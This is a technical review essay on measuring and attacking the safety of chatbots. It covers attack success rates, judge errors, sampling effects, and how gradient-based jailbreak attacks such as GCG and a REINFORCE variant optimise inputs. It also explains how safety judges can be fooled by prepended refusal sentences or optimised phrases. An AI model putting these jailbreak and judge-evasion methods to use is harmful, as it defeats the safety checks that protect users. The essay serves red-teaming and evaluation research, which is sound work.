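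A vague goal also makes attacks and defences harder to develop. An attack on a classifier can directly maximise the model's error, but harm has no formula, so automated attacks on text generators maximise a substitute. Defenders can't prove much about a system unless they can specify which inputs and outputs the proof should cover. Better judges would only partly help, because people who aren't experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

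Rando and colleagues report several opposing views. One is that the field is finally working on the real problem. On this view, small pixel changes were always a simplified stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could have set similar limits on chatbot attacks, such as a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can do anything, as real attackers can.

This may well explain why the problem looks harder, but it does not make results easier to compare. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should say whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. One clear example can demonstrate a vulnerability without an exact definition of harm. A claim that a defence works needs a much more precise definition, because it covers all the outputs the defence is supposed to prevent. A vague definition is therefore a bigger obstacle to transferring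 defences than to transferring attacks.

Another view is that chatbots have a simpler task than image classifiers. A classifier must recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

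Which side is right depends on what developers want to forbid. If it is a particular word, a filter can remove it from every response, which is a stronger guarantee than most classifiers can offer. If it is information, the condition y ∈ H may be too simple, because a series of responses that are each acceptable can together reveal that information. Developers also want the chatbot to answer ordinary chemistry questions. Whether it should answer a question depends on the input, so this part of the task resembles classification.

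Rando and colleagues see hardly any improvement in worst-case security. They distinguish this from progress in general, which they accept the field may be making because newer models are harder to attack than older ones.

### Does robust generation require robust scoring?

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Robust scoring may likewise be necessary for robust generation. A generative model assigns a probability to every response, so it also ranks responses. If an attack makes a harmful response more probable than a safe one, it might seem that the model can't be robust as a generator. If so, any weakness in ranking would imply a weakness in generation.

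A model can rank bad texts highly without generating them. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence in an English-to-German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial translations at each step, and it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

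*Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) compares the empty translation, which is obviously wrong, with the translation that beam search produced. On three translation tasks, the model gave the empty translation a higher probability for 7.5%, 29.8% and 31.7% of sentences.

The same can happen with random sampling. Suppose the empty translation has a probability of 0.001, the best sensible translation has 0.0005, and all sensible translations together have 0.99. The empty translation ranks first, but the model produces it only once in a thousand samples on average.

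These results come from older translation models and involve no attacker, and the problem is avoidable. In *Speeding Up Entmax*, other ways of turning the model's outputs into probabilities cut the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, and *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that training changes could bring it close to zero. Still, one real case of bad ranking without bad output shows that good ranking isn't strictly necessary.

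Chatbots can also be poor at ranking responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested models trained on human preferences. Most gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat did so in only 40% of pairs, or 53% after an adjustment for length. A reward model with this accuracy would be almost useless, but Llama-2-7B-Chat still worked as a chatbot.

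Length explains part of this result, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. But Chen and colleagues also found a more general gap between how well a model ranks responses and how well it writes them. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often raters prefer a model's responses to another model's. Once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point, the two measures tended to move in opposite directions.

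Good ranking also does not guarantee safe generation. If a refusal has a probability of 0.3 and each of 70,000 harmful responses has a probability of 0.00001, the refusal outranks every harmful response, but the model still writes a harmful response 70% of the time. Ranking a refusal first guarantees only that no single harmful response has a probability above one half.

Something similar can go wrong in training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. If π is the model in training and π_ref the model before training, the loss for a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r is

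−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ),

where β is a constant. The loss falls whenever y_c becomes more probable relative to y_r, even if both become less probable. For example, if the probability of y_c falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of y_r from 0.1 to 0.01, the preferred response goes from twice as probable to ten times as probable. The loss improves, but a probability of 0.19 has moved to other responses, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on whether those are safe.

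*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful responses, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs that contributed most to the shift, those with similar internal representations, reduced the problem. The refusal rates show that training on comparisons can make free text less safe, but they do not measure how well the model ranked the training pairs.

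The link between ranking and generation is strongest when a model has only a few possible outputs. If a chatbot grades a passage with one digit from 0 to 3 and always gives the most probable digit, it makes an error exactly when a wrong digit has the highest probability. Findings about scoring models should apply here with little change. They apply less well to long responses, where the risk depends on the total probability of all the harmful texts the model might write.

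## How attack success is measured when the output is free text

An attack success rate for a chatbot comes out of five steps. Researchers choose harmful requests, attack the model with each one, sample a response, have a judge label it and average the labels. With N requests, the reported rate is

R = (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the model's response to the attacked version of it, and J is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for a scoring model, but there J only compares two numbers, and nobody has to sample anything. For a chatbot, several of the steps can move R by ten percentage points or more while the model and the attack stay the same.

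### Choosing the requests

Most evaluations use public collections of 100 to 500 harmful requests, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that many studies test only part of a collection, sometimes as few as 40 requests, and often don't explain how they chose them. Small samples make the measured success rate imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Evaluations of scoring models have this problem too. Tamber and colleagues, for example, attacked their reward models on only 100 prompts.

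Chatbot developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some collections contain questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries. HarmBench also includes requests for copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues note that some developers never trained their models to refuse these, so a model may "fail" without any attack. Tests of rerankers avoid this problem because they score every model against the same relevance grades.

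### Running the attack

Small details of the set-up can change the measured success rate considerably. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable set-ups, varying the template that marks where the user's turn begins, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision of the model. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

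Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible space token. GCG searches for a prompt that makes a chosen opening phrase likely. When the researchers left the space token out of that phrase, the attack's success rate was 63% instead of 91%. Someone testing a new defence could easily mistake a drop caused by such a bug for robustness.

Researchers can catch many faulty robustness tests of image classifiers by removing all limits on the attacker. An attacker who can replace the whole image must succeed, so a failed attack means something is wrong with the test. The same check works for a reranker, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole passage can submit a relevant one. Schwinn and colleagues explain that it doesn't work for chatbots, where automated attacks often fail even without limits. A failed attack on a chatbot may therefore mean that the model is robust, the attack is weak or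 the test has a bug. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have later proved weaker than reported.

### Sampling a response

A scoring model gives the same text the same score each time, so an attacked passage either outranks the relevant one or doesn't. Many chatbot studies imitate this with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. Chatbots in everyday use normally sample their responses. If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one in k samples is

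1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independently sampled output, the chance of at least one success in 100 samples is 63%. A test with a single sample would miss the problem 99 times out of 100.

Two sets of requests with the same average p can have very different success rates when researchers draw more samples per request. If each of 100 requests has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response, one sample per request gives a success rate of about 10%, and 50 samples give more than 99%. If 10 of the requests always produce a harmful response and the other 90 never do, the rate is 10% however many samples the researchers draw.

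Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any attack. The judge flagged at least one response for 12% of requests after one sample, 31% after ten, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. The rate rose more slowly than it would have if every request carried the same 12% risk, which would have given 72% after ten samples. If a study compares an attack using 1,000 samples with a baseline using one, many of the successes credited to the attack could come from repeated sampling alone.

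The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. A version of GCG that uses feedback from a judge had a success rate of 37% against both Gemma 3 1B and Llama-3.1-8B with one sample. With 50 samples, its success rate was 84% against Gemma and 68% against Llama. Ordinary GCG succeeded less often against Gemma than Llama with one sample (25% vs. 32%) but more often with 50 (73% vs. 65%), though with 100 requests, these differences of 7 and 8 points could be due to chance.

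In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 10,000 responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, again without an attack. The table shows the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one response.

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
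| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper estimate. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model q, and correct for the alteration afterwards. With k samples, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) · Σ [p(yⱼ | x) / q(yⱼ | x)] · J(x, yⱼ),

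where p is the original model. A harmful response that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as only a thousandth of a failure. This way, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful response at all. The method needs access to the model's parameters.

The estimates also vary greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling can easily check the second estimate, but the first is far too small. Testing a single wording therefore poorly predicts how a model will respond when thousands of users ask the same question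 in different words.

### Labelling the response

Early studies often counted any response without a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this overcounts successes, because a chatbot may agree to help and then write something vague, irrelevant or false. They also found that attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable, so an attack can reduce refusals without producing much useful harmful information. Existing automated judges rated such attacks as far more effective than human raters did.

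The StrongREJECT judge measures usefulness as well as refusal. Under its grading instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, the judge decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the response was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. When in doubt, it should give the higher score. In 2024 StrongREJECT agreed with human raters better than several other automated methods did, and it's now one of the standard judges. Like other judges, it is a scoring model.

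Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 10% of harmless responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. If a defence then halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only to 12%.

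In general, if the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true rate t gives a reported rate

R = s·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (R − f) / (s − f).

With the numbers above, t = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. But the correction needs accurate values of s and f. If the judge actually flags 8% of harmless responses instead of 10%, the same reported rate of 14% means a true rate of 7.3%.

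Gao suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the example, precision is 45/140, or 32%, and the corrected rate is 4.5%, close to the true rate. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. If half the responses were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 90%, and applying that figure to the reported 14% would give 12.6%. Researchers therefore have to measure precision on outputs from the experiment they want to correct, as Gao recommends.

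Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data. Humans had labeled about 45% of the responses harmful. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose chatbots prompted to act as judges. The last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from its precision and recall (the share of harmful responses it catches).

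| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

So the same responses could support a reported success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao didn't try to optimise the chatbots' instructions, so they might have done better with different ones, and larger models may be much better judges. But the result shows that a success rate means little if the study doesn't report how well its judge works. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also compares judges, on 100 prompts and responses, and reports that one missed 74% of successful attacks and another wrongly flagged 23% of harmless responses.

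Judges may do even worse on the unusual text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with more than 6,000 human labels of responses from four models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

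These figures exaggerate how poorly judges perform in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers collected human labels only for responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The human labellers also rated whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT is meant to measure useful information, so some of the disagreement may be about the definition of harm. The study still gives good reason to distrust the positive labels from judges that are counted in a success rate.

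### Attacks on the judge

Since a judge is a scoring model, people can attack it like any other. Gao added harmless text around harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. A single refusal sentence at the start changed the verdict in 39% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B (of only 47 responses) and 88% for Qwen2.5-3B (of only 16). At least one of four such additions worked in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the chatbot.

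This method fooled the HarmBench classifier much less often, at a rate of 3.4%. But when Gao used the classifier's parameters to run a short GCG attack, 21 of 30 responses fooled it. Two people then checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge, and all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the opening refusal had also misled one of the human annotators.

Gao also cites *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras and colleagues, 2025), which found that style changes and text added at the start can fool safety classifiers. This weakness can make a defence look better than it is. If a developer trains a chatbot to apologise first but it still gives the harmful answer, the reported attack success rate may fall although the harm is the same.

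Attacks can also push a judge's scores up. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina and colleagues, 2024) found short phrases that led chatbots to give a text the highest score regardless of its quality. Phrases found on one model also worked on others. Judges were much more vulnerable when they scored one text at a time than when they compared two, and safety judges normally label one response at a time. The experiments measured judgments of text quality, not harm, so they don't show how often such phrases would inflate an attack success rate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness also depends heavily on the wording of its instructions.

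A researcher may exploit a judge without meaning to. Some attacks use a judge's feedback to improve the prompt, and others generate thousands of responses and keep any that the judge flags. In both cases, the attack may find the judge's mistakes instead of the chatbot's.

### More samples, more false alarms

Suppose a chatbot never writes anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. With one sample per request, the reported success rate is 1%. If each request is sampled 50 times and a single flagged response counts as a success, the rate rises to 39%, provided the judge's errors are independent.

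With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. That is close to the figures that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but its error rate may differ between models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors affect their estimates. Without human checks of the rare flagged responses, it is hard to know how much of the increase is real.

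Beyer, Scholten and colleagues had human labellers check 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The labellers confirmed 59% of those from greedy decoding, and 54% of those where StrongREJECT had flagged only one of many sampled responses. The researchers argue that sampling still reveals real failures, because most successful runs contained several flagged responses. Their adjusted numbers need some caution, because the single-sample rates in their table fall by only about a fifth, while a precision of 59% implies a fall of about two-fifths.

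Their general argument is sound, though. If each flagged response has a 54% chance of being harmful, three have a 90% chance of including at least one that is harmful. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, but a judge may well make the same mistake on three similar responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. In one example it gives, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many randomly altered prompts, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

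### Comparing two reported rates

Most studies report success rates to compare attacks, defences or models. A judge that made the same errors on everything could still rank them correctly. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by running the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as they expected from its stricter definition, but the gap between the two judges varied widely. It reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, enough to change a ranking. They had no human labels for these responses, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

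Human labels did change the result of a smaller comparison between two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge rated o1's responses safe on 87.5% of the StrongREJECT requests and Claude's on 78.9%, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's rate by 11 points and o1's by only 4.5.

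The original study also claimed that o1 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, but on the public test of 250 such requests, that difference was not statistically significant either (p ≈ 0.12). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues say the study's overall conclusion still holds because the study also used larger internal datasets, which outside researchers don't have.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends that researchers define exactly what they want to measure before comparing rates, and correct for judge errors that differ between the systems being compared. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using more than one judge and having people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. This takes little work and would reveal a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, but it would not show whether a difference of two or three percentage points is real.

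These papers are less independent than their number suggests. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the position paper by Schwinn and colleagues, and both studies led by Beyer come from overlapping teams around the Technical University of Munich. Gao works elsewhere, as do Angell and colleagues, and Gao's results support the same concern about judges.

### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that researchers should break the problem of harmful output into measurable parts. They want separate tests for different kinds of harm, because a single average may mix copyright, fairness and toxicity. They also want academic researchers to focus on open models, because a company can change a proprietary model or judge and make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

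A simple objective can remove judge error. If the test is whether a chatbot reveals a secret key, a program can search each response for the key, and researchers can draw as many samples as they like without accumulating false alarms. If failure means writing one exact response, they don't need to sample, because they can calculate that response's probability from the model. Such evaluations measure attack success almost as reliably as evaluations of scoring models do.

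A test that is easy to score may measure something other than what matters. A chatbot might reveal a secret key with a space between each character, and a simple search would miss it. The probability of one exact harmful response may be tiny even if the model often writes other harmful responses. A fixed opening phrase is also easy to detect, but a model can write "Sure, here is" and then refuse, or give a harmful answer that begins differently. StrongREJECT was a response to this kind of mistake. It judges how useful an answer is, which is harder than judging whether the model refused.

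Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues discuss the view that researchers shouldn't expect a perfectly objective measure of harmful language. On this view, researchers should keep improving the judges, and the field can make progress in the meantime, as image generation did with widely criticised metrics. This is reasonable for large effects, since an imperfect judge will usually detect a rise in attack success from 2% to 90%. It is less convincing for defences that claim to reduce an already low rate, because false alarms can then outnumber real failures.

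Simple objectives, such as extracting a secret key, are most useful for showing that a defence doesn't work. If an attacker can still extract the key, the defence has a weakness that can't be explained by an error from the judge. If the key stays secret, researchers still have to test whether the defence prevents harmful answers that no program can recognise.

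## How attacks search for an input, and what they optimise

An automated attack has a search method, which proposes changes to the input, and an objective, a number used to rank the proposals. Attacks on scoring models and on generative models use nearly the same search methods, but their objectives differ because a scoring model outputs the number the attacker wants to raise, while a generative model outputs text.

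### Estimating a token swap from the gradient

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but has to change text by replacing whole tokens. A 100-token passage and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 5 million single swaps, far too many to test one by one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every swap with one forward and one backward pass through the model.

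Inside the network, each token is a vector, known as its embedding. Let e_a be the embedding of the token at some position, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement, and s the model's score. The backward run gives the gradient g, which measures how steeply s rises or falls as each number in the vector changes. If the slope stayed the same all the way from e_a to e_b, the change in the score would be the distance moved times the slope. In reality the slope varies, so this is only an approximation:

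s(e_b) − s(e_a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose g = (0.5, −1), e_a = (1, 1) and e_b = (2, 0). Replacing a with b moves the vector by (1, −1), so the predicted gain is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 1.5. A replacement with embedding (0, 1) would move it by (−1, 0), for a predicted change of −0.5, so the attack selects b.

Applying the formula takes little computation because (e_b − e_a) · g equals e_b · g − e_a · g. In the example, these two products are 1 and −0.5. The attack computes one product for each token in the vocabulary and can then compare any two tokens with a single subtraction.

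Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. Changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier switch a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When one change was not enough, they used a beam search and recomputed the gradient after each change, because the gradient depends on the current text.

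The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the true score in the example is 0.5u − v − 2(u − 1)², where (u, v) is the embedding. At (1, 1) the gradient is still (0.5, −1), so the predicted gain is still 1.5. But the score falls from −0.5 to −1 at (2, 0), because the squared term, which has zero gradient at (1, 1), subtracts 2 at the new point. Token embeddings are usually some distance apart, so an attack does better if it checks its most promising swaps by running the model on them.

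### From HotFlip to GCG

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same step to generative models. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string over many rounds. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the token at each position. It then creates a batch of candidate strings, each with one token changed to a replacement drawn from these shortlists, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best.

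In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran GCG in a common set-up with 20 added tokens, 500 rounds and 512 candidates per round. That is 256,000 candidates per request, about twice the maximum in Tamber and colleagues' attacks on scoring models.

They also tested how much the gradient contributes. On Llama 3 8B, random swaps always worked less well than gradient-guided ones, so the gradient carries some information. But random swaps combined with a better objective beat standard GCG by a large margin. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. The gradient sometimes adds little against scoring models too. Random string edits succeeded against the reward model of Tamber and colleagues almost as quickly as gradient-guided swaps.

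### One target text as a stand-in for harm

To attack a reranker, someone edits an irrelevant passage to raise its score, s(q, d̃), while the relevant passage's score, s(q, d⁺), stays fixed. Each increase brings the attack closer to success, and it succeeds when the edited passage scores higher than the relevant one. As long as the edits leave the passage irrelevant, the attacker is maximising the same score that determines whether the reranker has failed.

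The objective matches success a little less closely for classifiers with several labels, where attacks usually try to lower the correct label's probability. If the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and three others have 0.20 each, the classifier is still right. If the correct label has 0.45 and another has 0.50, the classifier is wrong, even though this attack scores worse on the objective. An attacker who keeps lowering the correct label's probability will still succeed eventually, because some other label must overtake it.

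For a generative model, the corresponding quantity is the total probability of all harmful responses,

P(harm | x̃) = Σ p(y | x̃), over all y in H.

Nobody can compute this sum, because H is enormous and has no exact definition. GCG and most similar attacks instead choose one target text y*, usually an opening phrase that agrees to the request, and maximise

log p(y* | x̃) = Σ log p(y*_t | x̃, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1}), over all tokens t of the target.

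*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains why a fixed target is convenient for the attacker. To judge a real response, an attacker has to generate it token by token and pass the gradient back through every step. The text of a fixed target is already known, so a single run of the model gives the probability of each token in it. Carlini and colleagues also found that a model that began with harmful text usually continued in the same way.

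An attack can make the target opening likely without making the full response harmful. Geisler and colleagues show a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. This can mislead the search. Suppose prompt A gives the opening a probability of 0.6 and 1% of the continuations are harmful, while prompt B gives it a probability of 0.05 and 90% of the continuations are harmful. The attack ranks A above B, even though A leads to harm through this opening 0.6% of the time and B does so 4.5% of the time.

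The opposite error is to miss harmful responses that differ from the target. Suppose a model could phrase a harmful answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.00001, for a total of 1%. If a change to the prompt halves the probability of the target and doubles that of the other 999, the total rises to about 2%, but the objective gets worse, so the attack rejects the change.

The probability of a complete harmful answer is a lower bound on P(harm). But an answer of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability, which makes it a poor target. Attackers therefore target short openings, whose probability can exceed P(harm).

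Both errors matter for defences. A developer could train a model never to begin with the usual agreeable phrases, and fixed-target attacks would then fail whether or not the model had become safer. A failed attack on a scoring model can also be misleading, usually because the search was too weak. A larger search budget can fix that problem, but it can't correct an objective that targets the wrong text.

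### Weak attacks that looked like robust models

In mid-2023, shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tried two of the strongest language attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. ARCA replaces tokens one position at a time, and they regarded it as a stronger and more general successor to HotFlip. GBDA uses gradients to adjust a probability distribution over tokens.

The attacker could control up to 30 tokens, and the attack succeeded if the response contained a chosen toxic text of one to three tokens. In a chat, fixed markers separate the user's message from the model's reply, so the attacker cannot edit the text immediately before the reply. In earlier tests, the attacker could often edit that text, which makes an attack much easier. The table shows success rates with the attacker's tokens placed before or after the user's question.

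| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat, no safety training) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looks robust, and safety training seems to make a large difference when the tokens come after the question. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA did slightly worse against LLaMA, which had no safety training, than against Vicuna. So at least some of ARCA's failures must have another cause.

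To find out whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They took short pieces of Wikipedia text that GPT-2 almost always continues the same way, as it continues "Barack" with "Obama". They then tried up to a million contexts in front of each piece and looked for a rare continuation, one that appeared for about one context in a million. The attack had to find any context that produced this continuation, and brute force had already found one.

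ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even when they could control ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Since both attacks fail on most tests that are known to have a solution, their failure to break a model doesn't show that the model is robust.

These tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models took too much computation, and the rare continuations were not toxic. They show that the attacks were weak, but not that a better attack could succeed on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues found other evidence for that by attacking chat models that accept images, some of them built on Vicuna, and changing the image instead of the text. Pixels can change gradually, so ordinary gradient methods work well on them. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack made all four models they tested produce the chosen toxic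 text every time.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might do the same, and results from GCG soon supported this. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, standard GCG succeeded on 86% of harmful requests against Vicuna 1.5 7B. This is only loosely comparable with ARCA's 8%, because the model version, the requests and the definition of success all differ, but the gap is too wide for the earlier failures to count as evidence of robustness.

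Gradient-guided token swaps, which worked well on classifiers, did transfer to chat models with safety training, although a reader of the 2023 table would have concluded otherwise. A negative result about transfer therefore needs a check that the attack can find solutions known to exist.

Carlini and colleagues also encountered the main weakness of fixed targets. They counted any response containing the toxic text as a success, which was misleading in a few cases. In one, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and politely offered to help.

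### Optimising the expected judgement

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a judge. Their objective is the average judgement over the responses that the model might give,

maximise E[ J(y) ], with y sampled from p(· | x̃),

where J(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful the response y is. If J(y) were exactly the probability that y is harmful, this average would equal P(harm | x̃). The objective would then rise only when the model became more likely to produce harm, in whatever words.

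The attack must find token swaps that raise this average, but sampled text does not change smoothly when the prompt changes. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, instead changes the probabilities of the responses. The attack collects a few responses, has the judge score each one, and gives each a weight equal to its score minus the average score of the others. If three responses score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The attack then searches for a prompt that makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. GCG with a fixed target is the special case in which the only response is y*, with a weight of 1.

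At the start of an attack on a safe model, every sampled response is likely to be a refusal, so the scores can't guide the search. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four responses in each round: the old fixed target, one random sample, the greedy decoding response, and the most likely harmful response found so far.

They compared the two objectives on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the final responses. They ran both GCG and an attack based on projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches over blends of tokens and then rounds them to real ones. The table shows attack success rates.

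| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected judgement | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in every case, and on Llama 3 8B it more than doubled GCG's success rate. The new attack also beat standard GCG on that model for most running times, even when standard GCG had ten times as many rounds, so extra computing time doesn't fully explain the improvement.

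The largest relative change was on a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests with the fixed target, which made the defence look almost perfect, but on 23% with the new objective. The 50% reported in the abstract is not comparable, because it comes from an easier test that included only requests on which the attack had already worked against the unprotected model, and the attack could start from the harmful responses found there. Fixed targets chosen to suit the model raised the success rate to 14%, so a poor choice of opening phrase accounts for part of the original 2% result.

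The same HarmBench classifier guided the GCG attack and scored its success, so some of the gain may come from responses that the classifier wrongly counted as harmful. Such errors are less likely to explain the whole gain, because the PGD attack used a different HarmBench judge during its search and still gained 26 and 30 percentage points on the two Gemma models. However, both judges come from the same benchmark and may make the same mistakes. Geisler and colleagues say they found no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples, but they don't report a count of human labels. They also note that the model with circuit breakers often began to stutter late in its responses, which could make those responses less useful to an attacker.

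The evaluation used only one greedy response per request, so it did not measure the probability of harm over all sampled responses, which is the quantity in the objective.

Another experiment shows that most of the method's gain came from replacing the researchers' guess about what the model would say with harmful text the model had produced. On Llama 3 8B, the fixed target alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random sample gave 36%, and lengthening the target gave 34%. The rate rose to 56% when the researchers also included the harmful response found so far, and to 73% when they added the greedy response as well.

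In one attack, a random response became harmful in round 7 and the greedy response in round 17. The fixed target became more likely at first, then less likely once the greedy response was harmful. An attack that optimised for the fixed target would have scored this later stage as worse.

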